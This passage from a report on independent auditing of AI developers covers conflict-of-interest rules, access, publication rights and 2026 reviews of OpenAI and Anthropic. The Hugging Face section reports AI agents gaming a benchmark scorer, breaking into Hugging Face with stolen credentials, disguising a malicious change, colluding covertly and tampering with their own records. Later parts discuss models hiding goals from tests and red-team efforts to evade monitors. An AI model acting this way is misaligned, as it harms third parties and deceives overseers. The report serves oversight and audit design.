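Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid relying heavily on one client. In other industries, a common warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. A firm whose only work was auditing the six signatories of the White House accord for equal fees would get 16.7% from each, exceeding both limits. To keep a $1 million audit under 15%, a firm would need yearly fees of more than $6.7 million. They suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of client. A higher limit would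 be easier to meet, but it would not reduce the firm's dependence on each client.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that companies instead pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the initial money. They argue that philanthropy has helped so far but is too unpredictable and too small. Their fund would make reviewers less dependent on any one developer but not on developers as a group, especially if companies could stop contributing after a bad year. An industry body would also be a poor choice to select the reviewers.

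AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage founded, refuses cash from the leading AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Lab. This removes one source of pressure, but such a reviewer needs other funders, who may also have preferences.

### Shares, consulting and job offers

AB 1405 bars an audit if the auditor has an interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" independence. This wording can cover ties that nobody anticipated, but auditors may disagree about what is reasonable. A rule against holding shares is clearer, but many people own small stakes in AI companies through index funds, and former employees of a private company may not be able to sell their shares quickly. Brundage and colleagues leave these cases for more detailed standards.

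They also want a firm to keep its audits strictly separate from its consulting. Desai gives the example of a firm that evaluates safety controls it helped to design. That firm has a commercial reason to approve the controls, and its staff may share the assumptions behind them. Unlike most of the other conditions, a ban on such work removes a conflict of interest and probably also reduces the number of problems that designers and auditors both miss.

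Cooling-off periods restrict people who move between an auditor and an auditee. Earlier versions of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with an auditee for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to its official summary, the enacted version bars auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with an auditee only while they are taking part in the audit. It no longer sets a fixed period, though its general rule on relationships may still cover an auditor who used to work for the auditee.

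Brundage himself spent seven years at OpenAI and left in October 2024, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). A 12-month ban on auditing a former employer would have let him audit OpenAI from October 2025, whereas a three-year ban would keep him out until October 2027. His friendships there may well outlast either ban, but much of what he knew about the company's systems would be out of date by the end of the longer one.

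### Access and control of the method

According to Jefferson Public Radio, the open letter asks companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety employees. This standard is easier to check than the Code of Practice's "adequate" access, because an evaluator can ask what an employee doing the same work would see.

A company can still have good reasons to withhold some information, such as security or user privacy. Carly Tryens, writing for AVERI, argues that current rules demand security and privacy in audits but give little guidance on how to achieve them. Tryens recommends technology that lets an auditor run agreed checks on sensitive material without seeing all of it.

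Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, meaning that the auditor counts the refusal against the company's claim. Financial auditors already do something similar. The rule gives the company a reason to cooperate even if nobody has the legal power to force it to, as long as the auditor's report mentions the refusal.

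Deeper access to a model doesn't always produce better results. In AuditBench, tools that examined or altered a model's internal workings helped an AI reviewer find the easier planted behaviours but made it less successful on harder ones. Apollo Research (2026), which has a commercial interest in the question, argues that AI agents are especially hard to verify because they choose their own strategies. If so, reviewers may need design documents, logs and interviews with staff as well as access to the model itself.

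It matters who controls the method because whoever sets the scope of a review can exclude a fault from it. AEF-1 and Brundage and colleagues would let the reviewer choose what to measure, how to bring out the behaviour in question, and what counts as passing. SB 813 is narrower, requiring that the reviewer be free from the auditee's control "in reaching conclusions or making recommendations". A developer could perhaps satisfy this while limiting the review to single messages, since the reviewer would still be free to conclude anything about those messages.

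Even full control doesn't ensure that the reviewer will use a different method from the developer's, so a client should ask for that separately.

### The right to publish

The open letter calls for evaluators to have full editorial control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October.

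The companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic replied that evaluators control their methods, conclusions and publications if they have worked with it before, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval of the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

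Trade secrecy may be an excuse for withholding information, but it also poses a real problem because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a description of how a safeguard processes messages would help competitors and attackers, but it would also explain why requests split across several messages get past it.

Nobody seems to have measured how many findings such clauses suppress. But if they blocked half of a reviewer's findings, readers would lose as many true warnings as they would if the reviewer found half as many faults.

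If redacted reports included a note of where something is missing and why, readers could at least tell a redaction from a clean result. SB 813 requires such notes in the yearly reports that verification organisations make about their own methods, and the organisations must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law could have applied the same rule to audit reports. National Law Review noted that the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits at all.

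### Who checks the reviewer

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body similar to the PCAOB. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also propose a fund to study audit quality, financed by AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers. If AI companies provided most of the money, the people checking the auditors would face the same pressure as the auditors.

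SB 813 requires the agency to have a procedure for suspending or removing a verification organisation. The agency must consider conflicts of interest, poor documentation, false statements, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's competence. AB 1405 lets members of the public report misconduct by a registered auditor, but they will rarely know that an auditor has missed something, so complaints are more likely to reveal dishonesty than honest mistakes.

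There is moderate evidence that checking reviewers' work improves it. Repeat measurements seem to have helped in Gujarat, but the fall in the deficiency rates the PCAOB reports may partly reflect more lenient inspection. An AI equivalent of the PCAOB would need to measure its inspectors' consistency from the start.

### Reviewers inside the company

Although internal reviewers can't be independent of their company, they can be independent of the managers whose work they review. To that end, the Institute of Internal Auditors' professional standards require the head of internal audit to report to the board, which must also authorise that person's appointment and removal. The standards presume that auditors lack objectivity about any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. An independent assessor must examine the quality of the internal audit department at least once every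 five years.

The White House accord has a similar structure. The board committee receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, so managers shouldn't be able to keep a finding from the board simply by ignoring it. But the accord has no rules on who appoints the internal team, sets its pay or can dismiss its members. Boeing's managers could still use pay and furloughs to retaliate against certifiers after the company's reforms.

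The accord also requires the internal team to check that the controls work and to ensure that the company fixes any problems. These jobs can conflict, because if the team directs a repair, it will be reviewing its own work at the next check. The December announcement makes the roles even less clear. Under the accord, one group monitors the models and another checks the monitoring, but Reuters reported that the companies have now agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". A company could read this as permission for one team to do both.

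A reporting line to the board doesn't remove pressure to change findings. In a 2015 study of internal audit, more than half of the audit heads said someone had told them to omit or modify an important finding, although their profession already recommended reporting to the board. The study doesn't show whether those with a stronger line to the board faced less pressure.

The board committee could get more from its two sets of reports than a list of problems. Suppose the internal team finds 20 faults and the external auditor, working without the team's list, finds 15, of which 12 are the same. If the two searches were independent, the estimated total would be

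20 × 15 / 12 = 25

The internal team and the external auditor have together found 23 different faults. The auditor found 12 of the team's 20 faults, or 60%, and so probably found about 60% of all the faults. Since the auditor found 15 in total, there would be about 25 faults, with about two still to be found. This estimate is too low because both searches miss hard faults, so the committee should read it as a minimum. The accord doesn't require the external auditor to search before seeing the internal team's results. If the auditor starts from the team's list, the overlap shows very little about how many faults remain.

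### Would strict rules exclude the best reviewers?

Many of the people best able to review advanced AI have ties to its developers, so whether a strict rule helps depends on how much skill it costs. Suppose an expert with ties to the developer would find 70% of the faults and report 80% of those, exposing 56% in total. An outsider with no ties finds only 50% but reports them all. In that case, excluding the expert reduces the share of faults that readers learn about from 56% to 50%. The rule would help if the outsider could find more than 56%. (These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.)

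Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping the expertise of people who have recently left an AI company by hiring them as subcontractors on narrow technical questions, while an independent lead auditor takes responsibility for the report. In the example, this could expose up to 70% of the faults, if the expert searched as hard as before and told the lead auditor everything. But the lead auditor might be only a front for an expert who makes all the decisions. Brundage and colleagues reply that this could happen under any conflict-of-interest rule. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

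An expert with ties may not search as hard, though. Many auditors in Gujarat apparently didn't take readings at all when their clients preferred not to know. The arrangement is safer if the lead auditor decides what the expert must examine and keeps the raw results.

Eastland reports that the Trump administration nearly found outside evaluation unacceptable because many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism. Effective altruists try to calculate how to do the most good, and Eastland writes that they generally favour slowing AI development because they fear human extinction. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

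People who expect AI to be dangerous may interpret ambiguous results as signs of danger, so the concern about bias is reasonable. They might raise more false alarms, while a reviewer who depends on the developer and wants to please it might miss or soften more real faults. Neither tendency can be assumed from someone's background. A reviewer who owns shares in the developer can sell them, but a rule that excluded people for their beliefs would be hard to apply fairly and would let officials or companies remove reviewers whose conclusions they disliked.

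Evaluators who read the same papers and worry about the same dangers may all overlook a different kind of fault, even if none of them is biased. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, call for expertise in areas such as privacy, mental health and physical safety as well as cybersecurity, Jefferson Public Radio reported. A wider range of reviewers would probably reduce shared misses more than a test of loyalty would.

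The charge of "pseudoscience" concerns evaluators' methods, so they can't answer it with a stricter conflict-of-interest policy. They could answer it better by publishing how often they detect planted faults and how often they wrongly flag sound systems. The false-alarm rate would also show whether evaluators who worry about extinction exaggerate.

People also disagree about whether to make audits compulsory. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both California laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing just for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology replied that organisations often do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. New York's hiring law partly supports both views, since few employers published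 the compulsory audits and the city enforced the law weakly.

### Rules about mistakes and drift

The White House accord sets conditions for outside reviewers but has no rules on conflicts of interest or reviewer error. The open letter, as reported, covers conflicts, access and editorial control. Its call for several evaluation groups could also reduce the number of missed problems if the groups work differently. AB 1405 mainly concerns conduct and conflicts. It requires an auditor to sign a statement that the audit followed the law's provisions, but the statement does not cover whether the findings are accurate.

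SB 813 goes a little further by requiring the state agency to consider a reviewer's technical expertise and methods. ISO/IEC 42006 also sets competence requirements for auditors. But the fingerprint studies suggest that certificates and experience are a poor substitute for testing reviewers' competence.

Brundage and colleagues give reviewer error the most attention. They want evaluations that measure what they claim to measure, records good enough for another auditor to repeat the work, and an oversight body that examines finished audits. At AAL-4, several teams with "no shared dependencies" would verify the results. This is the closest any of these documents comes to a rule against reviewers all missing the same problem. However, it applies only at a level that nobody can yet reach, and it addresses only what the teams share with one another, though a tool shared with the auditee could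 matter just as much.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, offers a simpler protection by recommending that evaluators state what risk a test covers and in which contexts its results apply. A reader of the invented chatbot report could then see that it covered only single-message requests, even though the reviewer had never thought about requests spread over several messages.

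Drift in the reviewer gets much less attention than changes in the system under review. Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate should lapse or lose its grade when a model or its safeguards change. Desai describes a new certification scheme that retests AI agents every quarter. Both address outdated results, but neither would reveal that the reviewer had become more lenient. A quarterly retest might even hide this, because a worsening system could keep passing if the reviewer's standards fell at the same rate.

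SB 813 requires verification organisations to summarise their standards and methods each year. Readers could use these summaries to notice a deliberate change, but not a change in how reviewers apply the same written standard. Detecting that would require having the reviewers assess old cases again.

California could add such a test without a new law. SB 813 lists the minimum criteria the agency must consider, so the agency can add others. Applicants must already submit the metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency could also ask them to submit their results on planted faults, including false alarms and inconclusive answers, and to re-mark a fixed set of disguised cases each year.

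## Reviews carried out inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic allowed some outside reviews while lawmakers and standards bodies were still writing rules, and the companies and reviewers negotiated the terms case by case. Some of these reviewers have given unusually frank accounts of their work. Such accounts can show how a mistake happened or what pressure a reviewer felt, but there are too few to show how often either happens. Frank reviewers can also look worse than those who admit nothing.

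### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most seem to have been looking for information about the benchmark's scoring program so they could cheat it.

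METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the reviewers' account of their work at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, joined them on contract. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published their findings on 26 August. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them API credits to use its models. METR estimates that they used about $400,000 worth.

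OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions to investigate. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, how they worked together and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes would be enough.

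OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. It said a model first gained administrator access to the relevant system on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on 13 July. METR's analysis supported the end date, but checking the start date was outside its remit. According to OpenAI, agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July. METR's report therefore provides a lot of information about one attack but much less about whether OpenAI could have prevented it.

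OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, apart from the general scope and terms of the review. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR states on the first page that, apart from gaps noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. One of those gaps is information about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, which would help readers judge whether something similar could happen again.

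### What changed between visits

OpenAI originally planned a single visit of two days. If the reviewers had stopped there, they would have published a much weaker report.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What METR could say afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, about 285 by the end | It couldn't draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285, with roughly 30% of the agents' activity | It understood the agents' reasoning better but was unsure how sophisticated their cooperation was |
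| 15–16 August | About 1,300, with a bit over 90% of the activity | It could trace large joint projects, and found that agents had altered some of their own records |

After the first visit, METR asked for broader data but offered to publish without it, as long as the report was clear about what was missing. OpenAI accepted because collecting the data would have taken a lot of extra time.

During the second visit, a simple check showed that many transcripts were missing. METR took 100 random messages from the agents' message board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those to any of the 285 transcripts. Because the sample was small, the result was compatible with a true share of traceable messages anywhere from 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and traced 25% of them, but put the true share at roughly 30% because the search had missed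 some. It then collected a fuller set of transcripts and invited the reviewers back.

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of an intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. This is a sensible way to find an attack quickly, but it means a reviewer starts with the company's idea of what the attack looked like. The later search just looked for agents that had used the message board. METR matched 99 of 100 random messages to agents in the final set, and concluded that those agents were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. That conclusion is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, since 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 95%.

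The most important late finding was that some agents had tampered with the records of their own actions. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. An earlier search for deception had missed the tampering entirely. All the examples were small, obvious tests, and METR found no sign that an agent had used tampering to hide something bigger. But METR couldn't rule it out, because subtle tampering would be harder to see.

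The fuller data also corrected a mistake by the human reviewers. They had thought that a word that kept appearing in the messages referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, and that this agent had coordinated much of the work.

The reviewers had fuller data with each visit, but they also had more time, better analysis tools, and permission to process 400 million tokens (pieces of text) a minute instead of 40 million. So the three visits can't show how much each change helped. They do show that the same three people, reviewing the same incident, would have missed something serious if they had published two weeks earlier.

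### Analysis by a model that had taken part

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words. The reviewers therefore had most of the reading done by AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model.

About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the others ran on an internal research model that METR couldn't use. So the reviewers' main tool shared a component with the system under review and could have the same blind spots.

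METR reports several errors by the analysis agents:

- One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the reviewers didn't notice for some time.
- Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- A search for altered records missed some, including those of the agent that had started the message board.
- A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.

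METR expects there are other errors it didn't catch. The false alarms in the last example were easy to find because a person can check ten cases. Finding misses would have required checking the transcripts the search didn't flag.

The analysis agents were also too charitable. One of the attacking agents used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and described it as temporary diagnostics. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the attacker was being deceptive. METR then asked a second analysis agent, using the same model, to review the episode. Its assessment was even more charitable. It suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

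METR couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis, perhaps to protect other agents, although METR noticed no case of this. METR had some reason to worry, since copies of the model had cooperated in activity they recognised as unwanted.

Some results also depended heavily on definitions. One search found that at least 20% of agents had shown clear interest in altering their records, while earlier searches with looser criteria found about 50%. Both figures may be right, but a reader who saw only one would get a different impression of the agents than a reader who saw only the other.

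Short summaries omit some of these cautions. According to the thread reproduced in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In the full report, METR adds that its searches could have missed much stronger examples and that the analysis agents may have given too favorable an account.

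METR thinks that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that a similar investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI. But the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the reviewers had no time to read much of the output from three of their twelve final searches.

A model from another developer might have had different blind spots, but OpenAI would presumably have been reluctant to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. OpenAI could more easily have run a planted-fault test on the analysis agents by hiding invented passages of misbehaviour among the transcripts.

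### Wanting to be invited back

METR also disclosed that its human reviewers knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident, and that this affected their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. OpenAI commented on more than confidential information, and its comments led to corrections and to changes in the report's structure, emphasis and tone. METR stands by the report's substantive claims.

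METR made a similar admission earlier in the year. It said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. Readers who wanted to know which company was doing worst got less help than METR could perhaps have given them.

The pressure comes from METR's need for access rather than from fees. METR can't do its most valuable work without access, and only the companies can grant it. It relies on donations, accepts no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, although it makes heavy use of free tokens. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The $400,000 of credits from OpenAI is less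 than 1% of that, so losing such credits would hardly threaten METR's survival.

METR deserves credit for disclosing that it had reason to be gentle, since few reviewers do, but readers can't tell from the disclosure what the pressure changed. The reviewers' confidence in their conclusions isn't strong evidence that the pressure had little effect, because the advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiments knew they were biased but greatly underestimated how much.

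Critics including David Sacks, the former White House adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, which addresses concerns about money better than concerns about friendships. If the critics are right, we should expect METR to be more lenient with Anthropic than with other companies. Its published reviews of Anthropic offer a limited way to check this.

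### What METR made of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of these reports. Two reviews from the first half of 2026 concerned Claude Opus 4.6. In both, METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion but found serious weaknesses in the argument for it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the claim that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic gave METR the report's full text, including five passages it had removed from the public version, and a draft of its internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions.

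METR was unsure about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. The model might recognise a test and behave better than usual. Testers had also seen minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's main assessment had missed, which suggested there could be more. METR found little evidence of what the model could not do, and thought Anthropic's small staff survey would not reliably reveal dangerous new abilities.

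METR dropped or softened some of its objections after private discussions. Anthropic had scanned the tasks it used in training for signs that they rewarded a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had then done a basic check of those. After receiving this and other information, METR downgraded an issue from "significant" to "minor".

Private information could also make METR more suspicious. Anthropic admitted to METR, but not in its report, that an experiment on the model's ability to carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable than the published result implied. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

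METR was also more confident because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is useful evidence about failures people would notice, but much weaker evidence about whether the model was hiding its goals, because a model that did so successfully would also cause no visible incident.

The second review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), shows more clearly how a reviewer can catch an error in the company's evidence. It concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would automate research in dangerous fields. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model, with somewhat better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

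The least worried answer employees could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have looked like a unanimous "no". Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that their answers would help the company decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and METR thought this might encourage reassuring answers.

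Five of the 16 employees first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the other 11, to clarify what they had meant. This procedure could correct employees who had overstated the model's ability, but not those who had understated it. METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone to change their answer, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

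Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, as METR (2026) explains in its summary of the original review, so the correct result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer. METR dropped this point from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording, but it published both versions and recommended the original.

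METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a major field. It would probably have disagreed if it had been limited to Anthropic's report. The distinction matters because the next model might be more capable while the company's argument stays just as weak.

The terms of the second review gave Anthropic a general right to veto publication. Anthropic didn't use it and made no redactions. It also let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so readers could have noticed if it had never been published. Still, METR knew about the veto while writing, and said it wanted future agreements to cover redactions only.

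These two reviews are full of detailed criticism, which is some evidence against the charge that METR goes easy on Anthropic. It doesn't refute the charge, because a reviewer could criticise many details and still be too generous about the conclusion. A fairer test would be for another reviewer to judge the same report from the same private evidence.

METR has since reviewed two parts of Anthropic's next risk report, publishing its reviews on 20 October and 5 November. It has also tested monitors, the programs that watch for misbehaviour by AI agents inside both companies. At Anthropic, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of these monitors. At OpenAI, a METR employee and a Redwood employee did the same. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses. Such tests have an advantage over reading a company's report, because the reviewers know exactly what they did and can see whether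 the monitor detected it.

### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring embedded evaluators into the company. Six days later Anthropic announced the first. According to its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), staff of Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

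Accenture has business with Anthropic beyond the contract. eWeek's *Accenture and Anthropic Launch Massive AI Partnership* (2025) reported that the two companies launched a joint business group in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff. Anthropic said they would also invest together in a centre that designs AI products for Accenture's clients. A damaging finding about Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. The open letter on embedded evaluators, published on the same day as the September announcement, would rule out a reviewer with significant other business with the developer.

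Anthropic defends its choice of Accenture by pointing to the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI. It pays Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared pool. It also concedes that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The arrangement isn't exclusive, and Accenture expects to work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic's fee, but it would still have an interest in selling Claude.

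METR followed on 15 October, using its own funding. Six of its staff have desks and computers at Anthropic and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of model designs because evaluators may also work for its competitors. The company says it will generally try to share such details when a question really depends on them.

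The publication terms are much better than those of the spring. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards. That may be a reasonable way to build trust, but it also means SecureBio is writing its review while Anthropic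 decides whether to move SecureBio up a tier.

Anthropic expects its evaluators to have expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that expertise includes being able to tell when a test has failed, for instance because a model is pretending to be well behaved. This is one of the few published conditions that deal with a reviewer's mistakes, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't include a pass-or-fail test for it.

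Anthropic compares the system to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison isn't perfect. One important difference is that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, while METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

METR's embedded team also works separately from the rest of the organisation. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing. This protects confidential information, and might keep friendships formed on other projects from influencing the team. But it means fewer colleagues can spot the team's mistakes.

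### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's promise of employee-like access on the same day. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements for a first phase with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blog thezvi quotes the terms at length:

| Reviewer | What it will examine | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; needs confirmation of what employees say before publishing it |
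| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards | One training run; a broader review of monitoring awaits agreement on scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

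The reviewers will see material that outsiders rarely get, including unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. If Apollo's six people work full time, they will spend nearly 30 times as many working days on the project as METR's three people spent on the Hugging Face incident. METR can set its own priorities within the training run. Transluce will check whether OpenAI's tests can detect what they are meant to, which is especially relevant to reviewer error.

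Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when that information supports a conclusion, but it can't ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

The rule on interviews is stricter. If an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. OpenAI might have a fair reason, since employees can be wrong and a reviewer shouldn't publish rumours. But the rule also lets OpenAI hold back the only evidence it didn't write down itself. Apollo may still say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

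OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down. A reviewer that might one day sell itself to the company it reviews has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, though Goodfire's refusal suggests it cares about more than money.

Critics think the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. The blogger welcomes them and calls the four reviewers good choices, but points out that they can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can speak only to some employees. None of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety policies, which an embedded evaluator might be expected to do first. Nathan Calvin, another critic, called METR's project extremely narrow. OpenAI itself notes that the project covers less than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

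OpenAI replies that it designed the process with advice from the reviewers, to balance deep access with security and confidentiality. It says the agreements fulfill its commitments under the White House accord and are a first phase in a field without settled standards. Both sides could be right, since the accord commits OpenAI to much less than Altman called for. Whether the first phase leads to employee-like access will depend partly on what happens after the pilot projects end.

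The terms came out of talks over editorial control, which Reuters described in October in an account that the companies partly dispute. According to CNA, a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October METR published its own requests, which included private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about limits on access. Anthropic's agreement with METR was public a day later and included no veto. The timing is weak evidence that public attention helps reviewers get better terms, because the two sides may already have agreed in private.

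### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him orally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked trade secrets, which he denies.

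OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. A spokesperson quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* said an investigation had confirmed that all three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The company also said their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and spoke of a significant breach of trust.

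The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish details of a personnel matter, and the three may not know everything that the company's investigation found. But if the company never told them what it thought they had done wrong, they can't answer the accusation.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but METR was among the four reviewers in November. All three still saw the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise, and argued that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Balesni recalled that outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at the company.

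Even if OpenAI was right to fire the three employees, the dismissals could make later reviews less accurate. METR's reviewers spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers and depended on staff to explain how the company had put its data together. Wang warned that the remaining employees would conclude that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups. Employees who aren't sure what they may say will probably say less, and a reviewer can't easily notice what they leave out. OpenAI could reduce this risk without settling whether the firings were justified, by telling staff in writing what they may share with each reviewer and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules.

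## Keeping a record of the reviewer's work that others can check

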